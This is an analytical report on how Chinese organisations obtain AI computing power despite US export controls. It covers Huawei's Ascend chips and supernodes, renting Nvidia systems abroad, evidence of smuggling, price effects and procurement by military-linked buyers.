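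## What can replace restricted Nvidia systems at scale?

A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted GPUs can use chips designed in China or rent Nvidia systems in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that, at the end of 2025, each option gave Chinese organisations at least twice as much computing power as smuggled chips did.

### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend processors are the leading Chinese alternative. The table compares them with the H200 and the B300, Nvidia's fastest Blackwell-generation GPU.

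| Chip | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | No 4-bit circuits | 141 | 4.8 | Since 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 | Since 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | No 4-bit circuits | 128 | 3.2 | Since 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | Planned for early 2027 |

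*刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports that Huawei announced the 960DT's speeds in September 2026. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the memory figures. Under the US rules' formula, the chip's total processing performance (TPP) will be 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, almost the same as the H200's. It will have twice the H200's memory and bandwidth. Compared with the B300, it will have less than half the 8-bit speed and less than a third of the 4-bit speed, but 20% more bandwidth. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has more bandwidth than either chip, at about 22 TB/s.

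The "DT" in 960DT stands for decoding and training. Decoding is the stage of inference in which a model generates its answer token by token, and its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Eight 960DTs would hold Kimi K3 as published, and their bandwidth would allow at most about 560 tokens per second for one user, compared with 467 for eight B300s. Actual speeds would be far lower on both.

The first stage of inference, prefill, processes the user's prompt and depends more on arithmetic. Huawei plans a separate chip for it, the 960PR, with cheaper and slower memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (2026) lists 192 GB of memory at 2.4 TB/s and 8 petaflops at 4 bits. The 8-petaflop figure needs confirmation, because Huawei said both 960 chips would double their predecessors' performance, which would put the 960PR at 4 petaflops.

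Other Chinese designers include Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu. Their products are generally less powerful. Moore Threads' S5000 has 80 GB of memory, about half the H200's 8-bit speed and a third of its bandwidth. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E has 96 GB, as much as Nvidia's H20, and uses about 400 W, compared with 700 W for an H200. Alibaba has said little about the chip's computing speed.

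### Joining hundreds of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them, which works only if the chips can exchange results quickly. In an ordinary cluster, the links between servers are much slower than the links inside them. Huawei's supernodes extend these faster internal links across many servers, so software can treat hundreds of chips as one machine.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such system in commercial use. It has 384 Ascend 910 chips (the two-die version, usually called the 910C) and 192 CPUs. Twelve racks hold 48 servers, and four more hold the central switches. Each server contains seven switch chips, and each of those connects to 16 central switches. Each central switch has 48 ports, one for every server. Together, the central switches can carry as much traffic as all the servers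 can send. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond.

This design uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kW, more than four times as much as a 72-GPU Blackwell rack. It does about 1.8 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a rack of B300s, so each operation takes roughly 2.4 times as much energy. At 4 bits the comparison is much worse for Huawei, because the 910C does 4-bit operations no faster than 8-bit ones.

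Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they would equal about 290,000 H100s. However, *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) attributes the same 1,000 deployments to the newer Ascend 950. The article also reports that Huawei showed a working 950 system with 1,024 chips in July 2026 and had planned an 8,192-chip version for the end of the year.

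Huawei's next supernode will connect 4,096 Ascend 960s. In most data centres, plug-in modules at the edge of a server turn electrical signals into light for the optical cables. Huawei will instead put the converters next to the chips, a design called near-packaged optics. Huawei says 5,500 of these converters replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 W per Ascend chip. The air-cooled version of the supernode is due in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth, at least a quarter after the 960DT.

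Huawei argues that these large groups help most in training. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster built from ordinary eight-chip servers. In Huawei's simulation, 4,096-chip supernodes raised the share of peak speed that such a cluster achieves by a factor of 2.75. At the same event, another Huawei executive said the share rises from 20% to 35%, a factor of only 1.75.

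The smaller claim is easier to believe. If communication takes 40% of training time, eliminating it makes training only 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times faster. A 2.75-fold gain from faster communication alone would require communication to take at least 64% of training time. Even 35% model FLOPs utilization would be slightly below the 38% to 43% that Meta reported when training Llama 3 on H100s, although Meta's cluster was much smaller.

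### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, tested CloudMatrix384 with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Like Kimi K3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, so the system must send every token to several experts in each layer and then collect the results.

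The researchers assigned separate groups of chips to prefill and decoding. For decoding, they spread the experts over as many as 320 dies (160 two-die chips), with one expert per die. No die then has to run several experts in turn, but nearly every step requires communication between servers. On a slow network, the delays would cancel out much of the gain.

| | Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | H800, DeepSeek's service |
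|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decoding, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 1,850 |
| Peak 8-bit speed, petaflops | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Each Ascend chip generated slightly more text than an H800 and processed prompts 66% faster, despite its lower peak speed. Each user received at least 20 tokens per second, which implies about 97 users per chip. When the minimum was raised to 67 tokens per second, each chip's total output fell to 538 tokens per second, enough for about eight users.

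The comparison favours Huawei because the company tested fixed-length prompts under controlled conditions, while DeepSeek's figures are averages for a public service. The H800 also has less than half the NVLink speed of an H100. Still, the results are good evidence that an Ascend supernode can serve a large open-weight model at a useful speed. In August 2025, Huawei Cloud claimed a further improvement to 2,400 tokens per second per chip, at the same minimum speed for each user.

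Huawei's main announcements in 2026 were about peak speeds and system sizes. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei Cloud planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November. Customers could then test the newer chips themselves.

### Which models use Chinese chips?

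The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei's goal as making Ascend chips able to run every AI model. Chinese developers increasingly support this goal. When the start-up Zhipu released its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 in February 2026, it said the model could run on chips from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. DeepSeek also adapted V4, its 2026 flagship, to Ascend. These are company statements about inference and do not show how fast or cheaply the models run.

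Claims about training are rarer and mostly concern less prominent models. Zhipu said it trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, an open-weight language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own chips in 2025 and reported using 30% of their peak speed.

Outside reporting is less favourable. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. That attempt used older chips and software, so it is weak evidence about the 950 or 960. But it is consistent with reports that, more than a year later, Beijing wanted companies to reserve Nvidia's chips for training.

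Commercial success is weaker evidence of a chip's quality than technical tests are. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, says Ascend's share of the Chinese market has passed Nvidia's (界面新闻, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, 2026). But Nvidia had by then lost nearly all access to that market, so Huawei could have overtaken it without making a better product.

### Moving software from CUDA

Most AI developers write models in PyTorch or a similar framework, which relies on lower-level software to run the calculations. Nvidia's GPUs use CUDA for this. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which includes a driver, a program that manages calculations and memory, and libraries of ready-made routines.

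A model that uses only standard PyTorch operations can run on Ascend through an adapter with few code changes, a move that Zuo and 45 colleagues call "almost friction-free". Their own experiment suggests that high performance takes more work. DeepSeek distributes R1's parameters as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support in hardware. The researchers therefore converted the model to 8-bit integers and compared its answers with those of the original service on 16 benchmarks. They also optimised routines for the model's attention mechanism, matrix multiplication and communication between chips.

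Much of this work has to be done only once per model. If Huawei or a cloud company prepares an efficient version of an open-weight model, thousands of customers can use it without touching the underlying code. A laboratory that invents a new architecture every few months has to keep rewriting that code. Training is also riskier than inference, because a small numerical error can spoil weeks of work, while an error in inference affects only some answers.

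李 reports that CANN now has more than 5,000 active developers a month, 61% of them from outside Huawei. Nvidia reports millions of CUDA developers. The two companies measure different things, but someone with a CUDA problem is clearly more likely to find an existing solution than someone with a CANN problem.

### How many chips can China make?

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to a September 2025 Bloomberg report. Those chips would equal about 456,000 H100s, fewer than the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei could produce up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, enough for 800,000 two-die chips.

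Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The ratio falls because Nvidia's production and chip speeds are growing faster than Huawei's. McGuire made the forecast before Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, so the figure for 2027 may be too low.

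Huawei admits that it cannot make enough AI chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (三立新聞網, 2026) quotes Huawei's Xu as saying that capacity is too tight to meet demand even within China. It also reports that Huawei cut the planned number of chips in its 960 supernode by 74%, from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts quoted in the article blame shortages of chips and memory. Huawei might also have found the smaller machine easier to run, but Xu's comments support the experts' explanation.

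The first limit is the supply of logic dies. SMIC, which runs China's best chip factories, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. It has to repeat more steps on each wafer, which slows production and spoils more dies. Huawei partly avoided this problem with a stockpile of dies made by TSMC. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies. That was enough for about a million 910Cs, but the dies cannot be used in 950s or 960s.

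High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. No Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with memory it had designed itself but had not named the memory's manufacturer.

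*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective 960DT customers to supply their own high-bandwidth memory, a strong sign of scarcity. The three foreign producers need US permission to sell such memory to China, so customers may have no easier access to it than Huawei does. The request could create a market for diverted memory.

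Huawei's engineers are working on a memory stack with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as in HBM4, the newest standard. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each, so doubling the number of wires lets each run at half the speed for the same bandwidth. This might let a less advanced factory make competitive memory. Huawei plans to present the design at a conference in February 2027, but would still be far from producing millions of stacks.

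US export controls give buyers outside China another reason to hesitate. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910-series chips anywhere in the world could violate those controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them.

### Renting Nvidia systems abroad

Renting Nvidia servers abroad avoids both the software problem and the shortage of Chinese chips. A company headquartered outside China buys the servers and installs them in, for example, Malaysia. A Chinese developer then leases some or all of them, and its engineers use them over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally lawful if the data centre had obtained the GPUs legally and the work did not serve prohibited military purposes. The owner had to be headquartered outside China because a Chinese company's own subsidiary would have needed a licence to buy the same servers.

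Developers sometimes carry data to overseas servers by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives that held 4.8 petabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia, or about 2,400 GPUs at eight per server.

Southeast Asia is the main location but not the only one. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using most of about 15,000 Nvidia B200s at a data centre in Osaka, through an intermediary. Together the 15,000 chips have a TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The rule's data-centre requirement applies everywhere, including Japan.

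*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 New York Times investigation of the region's data centre industry. The newspaper found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with Chinese customers or part-owners. American investors, including banks and state pension funds, had put almost $7.5 billion into China-linked businesses that build, equip or run data centres there.

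One example is Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish in 2017. Bridge opened a site in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022 and raised about $2.8 billion from international banks in 2025. Its backers include California's public employee pension fund. The Times also found that Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and that Alibaba was its main customer and financial backer.

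The investments were legal. Neither total measures how much computing Chinese companies used. The 29 data centres could include one with a single small Chinese tenant and another that serves only ByteDance, and some of the $7.5 billion went to companies with other customers. But *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the industry and says Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

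Chinese developers cannot avoid the new restrictions by renting another American company's chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) points out that the November rule defines products by export classification and names no chipmaker. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and Google's seventh-generation AI processor, Ironwood, has about 36,900. Both far exceed the 4,800 threshold at which controls apply to any data-centre chip.

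### What changed after November 2026

Chinese companies expected tighter rules. On 12 November, four days before BIS announced them, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that the companies were hurrying to rent computing power abroad. Contracts signed then may not last, because existing data centres above the threshold will also need a licence from February 2027.

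New supply was affected first. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. According to Faisal, the Times reported that Nvidia halted "some" sales to the four countries. Singapore's government began consulting affected companies and said it did not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

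Investors expect lasting damage. The Times calculated that the share prices of Bitdeer and several other data-centre companies more than halved between late September and early December, cutting their combined market value by over $3.5 billion. The decline began well before the rule, so export controls may not explain all of it. The rule does not ban shipments or rentals outright, so BIS could still grant licences.

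Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing and slow their next AI models. Lau had little reason to exaggerate bad news to shareholders, so his statement suggests that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, does not expect domestic chips to replace its rented GPUs quickly.

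## Do diversion and substitution defeat the controls?

According to ChinaTalk's figures, about half of the AI computing power available to Chinese organisations at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts the share at almost half. Whether this means the controls have failed depends on what they are meant to achieve.

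The stated purpose of the October 2022 rule, which Gerut quotes, was to restrict China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance. Supporters now also want to preserve an American lead. In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists told the attorney general in a letter that smuggling threatens that lead, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

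The controls could serve four aims, and defeating each would take a very different amount of hardware. To slow frontier training, they must deny developers the thousands of GPUs needed for each final run and the many more needed for experiments. To limit large-scale use, they must deny developers the servers needed to reach millions of customers. To prevent military use, they may have to stop even a single server. They cannot prevent all use, because a gaming card can run a capable open-weight model.

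### Prices and shortages

In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, sees smuggling as a sign of China's "massive shortfall" of domestic chips. On this view, the controls work despite leaks, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive later and come without support.

Prices support the argument much better for 2026 than for 2025. Reuters' *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that an eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in China in late 2025, only 14% more than the American price of about $500,000. By April 2026 the Chinese price was about 7 million yuan ($1 million), around 80% above an American price of $550,000. Industry sources linked the jump to the prosecution of Liaw and the wider crackdown on smuggling.

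*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware), which relays a Financial Times report, describes similar price rises for older and smaller products. The table also includes the H200 price that AsiaOne reported.

| Product | Earlier price in China (yuan) | Price in 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300s | 4 million | 7 million |
| Nvidia's own B300 system | About 4 million | Over 8 million |
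| Server with eight H200s | About 2 million | Over 6 million |
| A100 server | 200,000 | Up to 600,000 |
| RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | 50,000 | Up to 130,000 |

Two factors besides enforcement could also help explain why the price of a B300 server rose by 75% in China. Beijing was blocking H200 imports, and three leading Chinese developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold in a few months. But the American price rose by only 10%, so the shortage was mostly specific to China.

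Renting GPUs used to be cheaper in China than in the United States because smuggled ones were plentiful. The Financial Times found that Chinese rates now match or exceed American ones. The rent for a B300 server reached 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.65 per GPU-hour.

At the April prices, a buyer of 2,000 to 3,000 B300s would pay $110 million to $170 million more in China than in the United States. A start-up would struggle to pay that. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could afford it, since they ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia graphics cards. But large companies avoid owning restricted hardware for fear of US sanctions.

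Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China trailed the United States by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). In December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint on it.

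There is evidence of a shortage beyond the statements of founders, who have a reason to blame hardware when a model disappoints. Tencent's president told shareholders much the same thing, and Moonshot gave up revenue by turning away paying subscribers.

The delay is harder to measure. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which is within Liang's range. Mozilla's four-month estimate compared open models with closed ones. None of these figures shows how large the gap would have been without export controls, or with controls that did not leak.

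### Did DeepSeek train on restricted chips?

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who signed the November letter, argues that leaks are already large enough to matter. In February 2026 he accused China's leading AI companies of "brazenly violating" US export controls. DeepSeek is the best-known example.

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until late 2023. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company also had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain more. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that DeepSeek had smuggled chips into China to train its next model.

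A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell GPUs, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Public technical evidence followed in November with Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers that depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on the GPU's layout, including its number of processor cores. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the traces.

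The method matched both of DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, and four recent models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Blackwell GPUs. The best match for each of the six models was at least 49 standard deviations, whereas chance alone should have produced about 8 at most. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell GPUs, but it does not prove smuggling. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the traces show which chip created the initial weights, not which chips did the training or where they were. If a non-Chinese company owned the GPUs and kept them in Malaysia, DeepSeek could generally have rented them legally at the time. The claim about Inner Mongolia would prove smuggling if true, but the evidence for it is secret.

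The evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similar. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios, citing US intelligence, said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Moonshot had to join eight-GPU Blackwell servers across several data centres. That fits poorly with the model's weights, which match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells in 72-GPU racks. Moonshot may have started the model on one system and trained it on another. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings also indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but the company disputes the filings.

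Some evidence suggests that fewer chips were diverted. Nvidia has said that, after visiting more warehouses, it identified "substantially" all the Megaspeed chips it had earlier failed to find. If so, the roughly 50,000 missing GPUs had not been smuggled by the time Nvidia counted them. However, two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

Other allegations point the opposite way. Two unnamed people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, though some may belong to cases already on its list.

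### Have the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage rivals such as Huawei from trying to catch up. Huang also warned that American companies would lose a market that could reach $50 billion a year.

Nvidia has been losing the Chinese market. Reuters put its share at 55% in April 2026, and by November the company was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its next quarter, according to Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. But $50 billion is only about half of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so losing China has not left the company short of money for research.

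China began trying to make its own chips well before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in 2018. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

The controls could still have accelerated a programme that already existed. China added 344 billion yuan to its semiconductor fund in 2024, and developers who once had little reason to leave Nvidia now adapt their models to domestic chips. Chen reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a small model from the Chinese company SenseTime on the day it was released in November 2026.

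The case for selling more weakened in 2026, when Washington allowed H200 exports but Beijing held most of them back and continued to favour domestic chips. Huang could reply that earlier controls had taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers, but if so, lifting the controls now would not restore the old market.

Huawei's output is also limited by its factories and memory supply, even if demand grows. US restrictions on chipmaking equipment slow the expansion of both, so US policy can increase demand for Huawei's chips while limiting how many it can supply. China's leading developers still relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. One Chinese researcher told a publication cited by Tom's Hardware that training frontier models on domestic chips was difficult or impossible.

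### Better algorithms and open weights

Fortune (2026) describes how Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones despite the controls. Another Fortune article (2026) suggests the controls may have contributed to the low prices of Chinese models. If software can make up for missing hardware, limits on hardware should matter less.

DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's slow links shows that restrictions can prompt useful engineering, but they did not create the company's skills. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces these skills partly to High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Trading firms like it often run their own data centres, and High-Flyer was already one of China's top hedge funds in 2019.

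MiniMax's M4 shows that a model can become more efficient while computing power remains scarce. The company redesigned the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters certain calculations. Yan said overall efficiency rose 55-fold in two months (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*), but at the same event still named computing power as the main constraint.

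American developers have far more GPUs and can use the same efficiency methods, especially when Chinese companies publish their models. Efficiency gains therefore help China reach a given level of ability sooner but do not necessarily close the gap with the leader. Distillation, which trains a model using a stronger model's output, helps a follower more. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

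One training run needs little hardware compared with what has been smuggled into China. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's final run took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, if Moonshot trained it on the type of hardware that matches its weights. Even 3,000 would provide only about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But a developer also needs GPUs for experiments, failed runs and, above all, serving customers, so the controls may limit how often Chinese companies can try new ideas more than whether they can train a large model at all.

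Companies outside China can run Chinese open-weight models on their own GPUs, so using these models abroad doesn't require chips in China. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models accounted for 32% of the world's token use in March 2026. The controls can slow AI services inside China without preventing Chinese models from spreading elsewhere.

### Which leaks undermine which aims

The table compares how much each leak or substitute undermines the four aims in China.

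| Leak or substitute | Slowing frontier training | Limiting large-scale use | Denying military use | Preventing any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few diverted GPUs | Hardly | Hardly | Seriously | Completely |
| Thousands of diverted servers | Seriously | Partly | Seriously | Completely |
| Nvidia systems rented abroad | Seriously, until the 2026 rule | Seriously, until the 2026 rule | Partly | Completely |
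| Chinese-made chips | Partly | Seriously | Seriously | Completely |
| Open weights on ordinary hardware | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Completely |

Overseas rental is less useful to armed forces because they probably do not want secret data on foreign machines. Chinese-made chips are better suited to inference than to frontier training, and the armed forces can claim priority when supplies are short. The controls have the best chance of limiting how many customers Chinese companies serve and how many experiments they run, because both need sustained access to large clusters.

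### Military buyers in China

Procurement records from institutions close to China's military cast doubt on Huang's 2025 argument that the military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The university researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

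The H200s cost about $61,500 each, more than two and a half times as much as the GPUs in Hsu's Lenovo order. The price evidently did not deter a buyer that needed only two.

The university's cybersecurity school also rented access to servers with eight H200s each. Two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan (about 63,000 yuan a month), covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt an existing model for particular tasks. The January 2026 licensing policy requires safeguards against such remote use of exported H200s, but the records contain little information about where the chips came from or where the servers were.

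That university is unlikely to be an isolated case. CNN found that at least six blacklisted Chinese universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two known for military ties had done so in recent months.

None of this proves that the GPUs ended up in weapons research. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school. A separate university contract was for at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. Such simulations can help design a missile or a civilian bridge, and the description alone doesn't show which was intended.

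Military users can also benefit from a commercial company's GPUs without owning any. In January 2026, Representative Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). That June, the White House reportedly held back a plan to put DeepSeek on the Entity List for supporting military and intelligence operations, to avoid escalating tensions with China (Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*). Listing DeepSeek would restrict its hardware purchases, but the military could keep using the open-weight models it had already downloaded.

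### Russia and Iran

Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American. Most are cheap, widely available parts such as microcontrollers, so stopping them is harder than tracking $281,000 servers.

Trade records reported by Bloomberg in October 2024 are better evidence of a Russian market for AI hardware. They showed that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. That server model holds eight Nvidia or AMD data-centre GPUs, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900 GPUs. That is enough to train a large AI model, although the records do not show who used the servers or for what.

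There is much less evidence about Iran. None of the prosecutions above concerns AI servers for Iranian buyers, which could mean little hardware has gone there or that investigators have concentrated on China. US sanctions prohibit almost all exports to Iran, not only advanced GPUs. They may keep large clusters scarce, but they are unlikely to stop Iranians from running a model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which needs only a gaming card from 2020.
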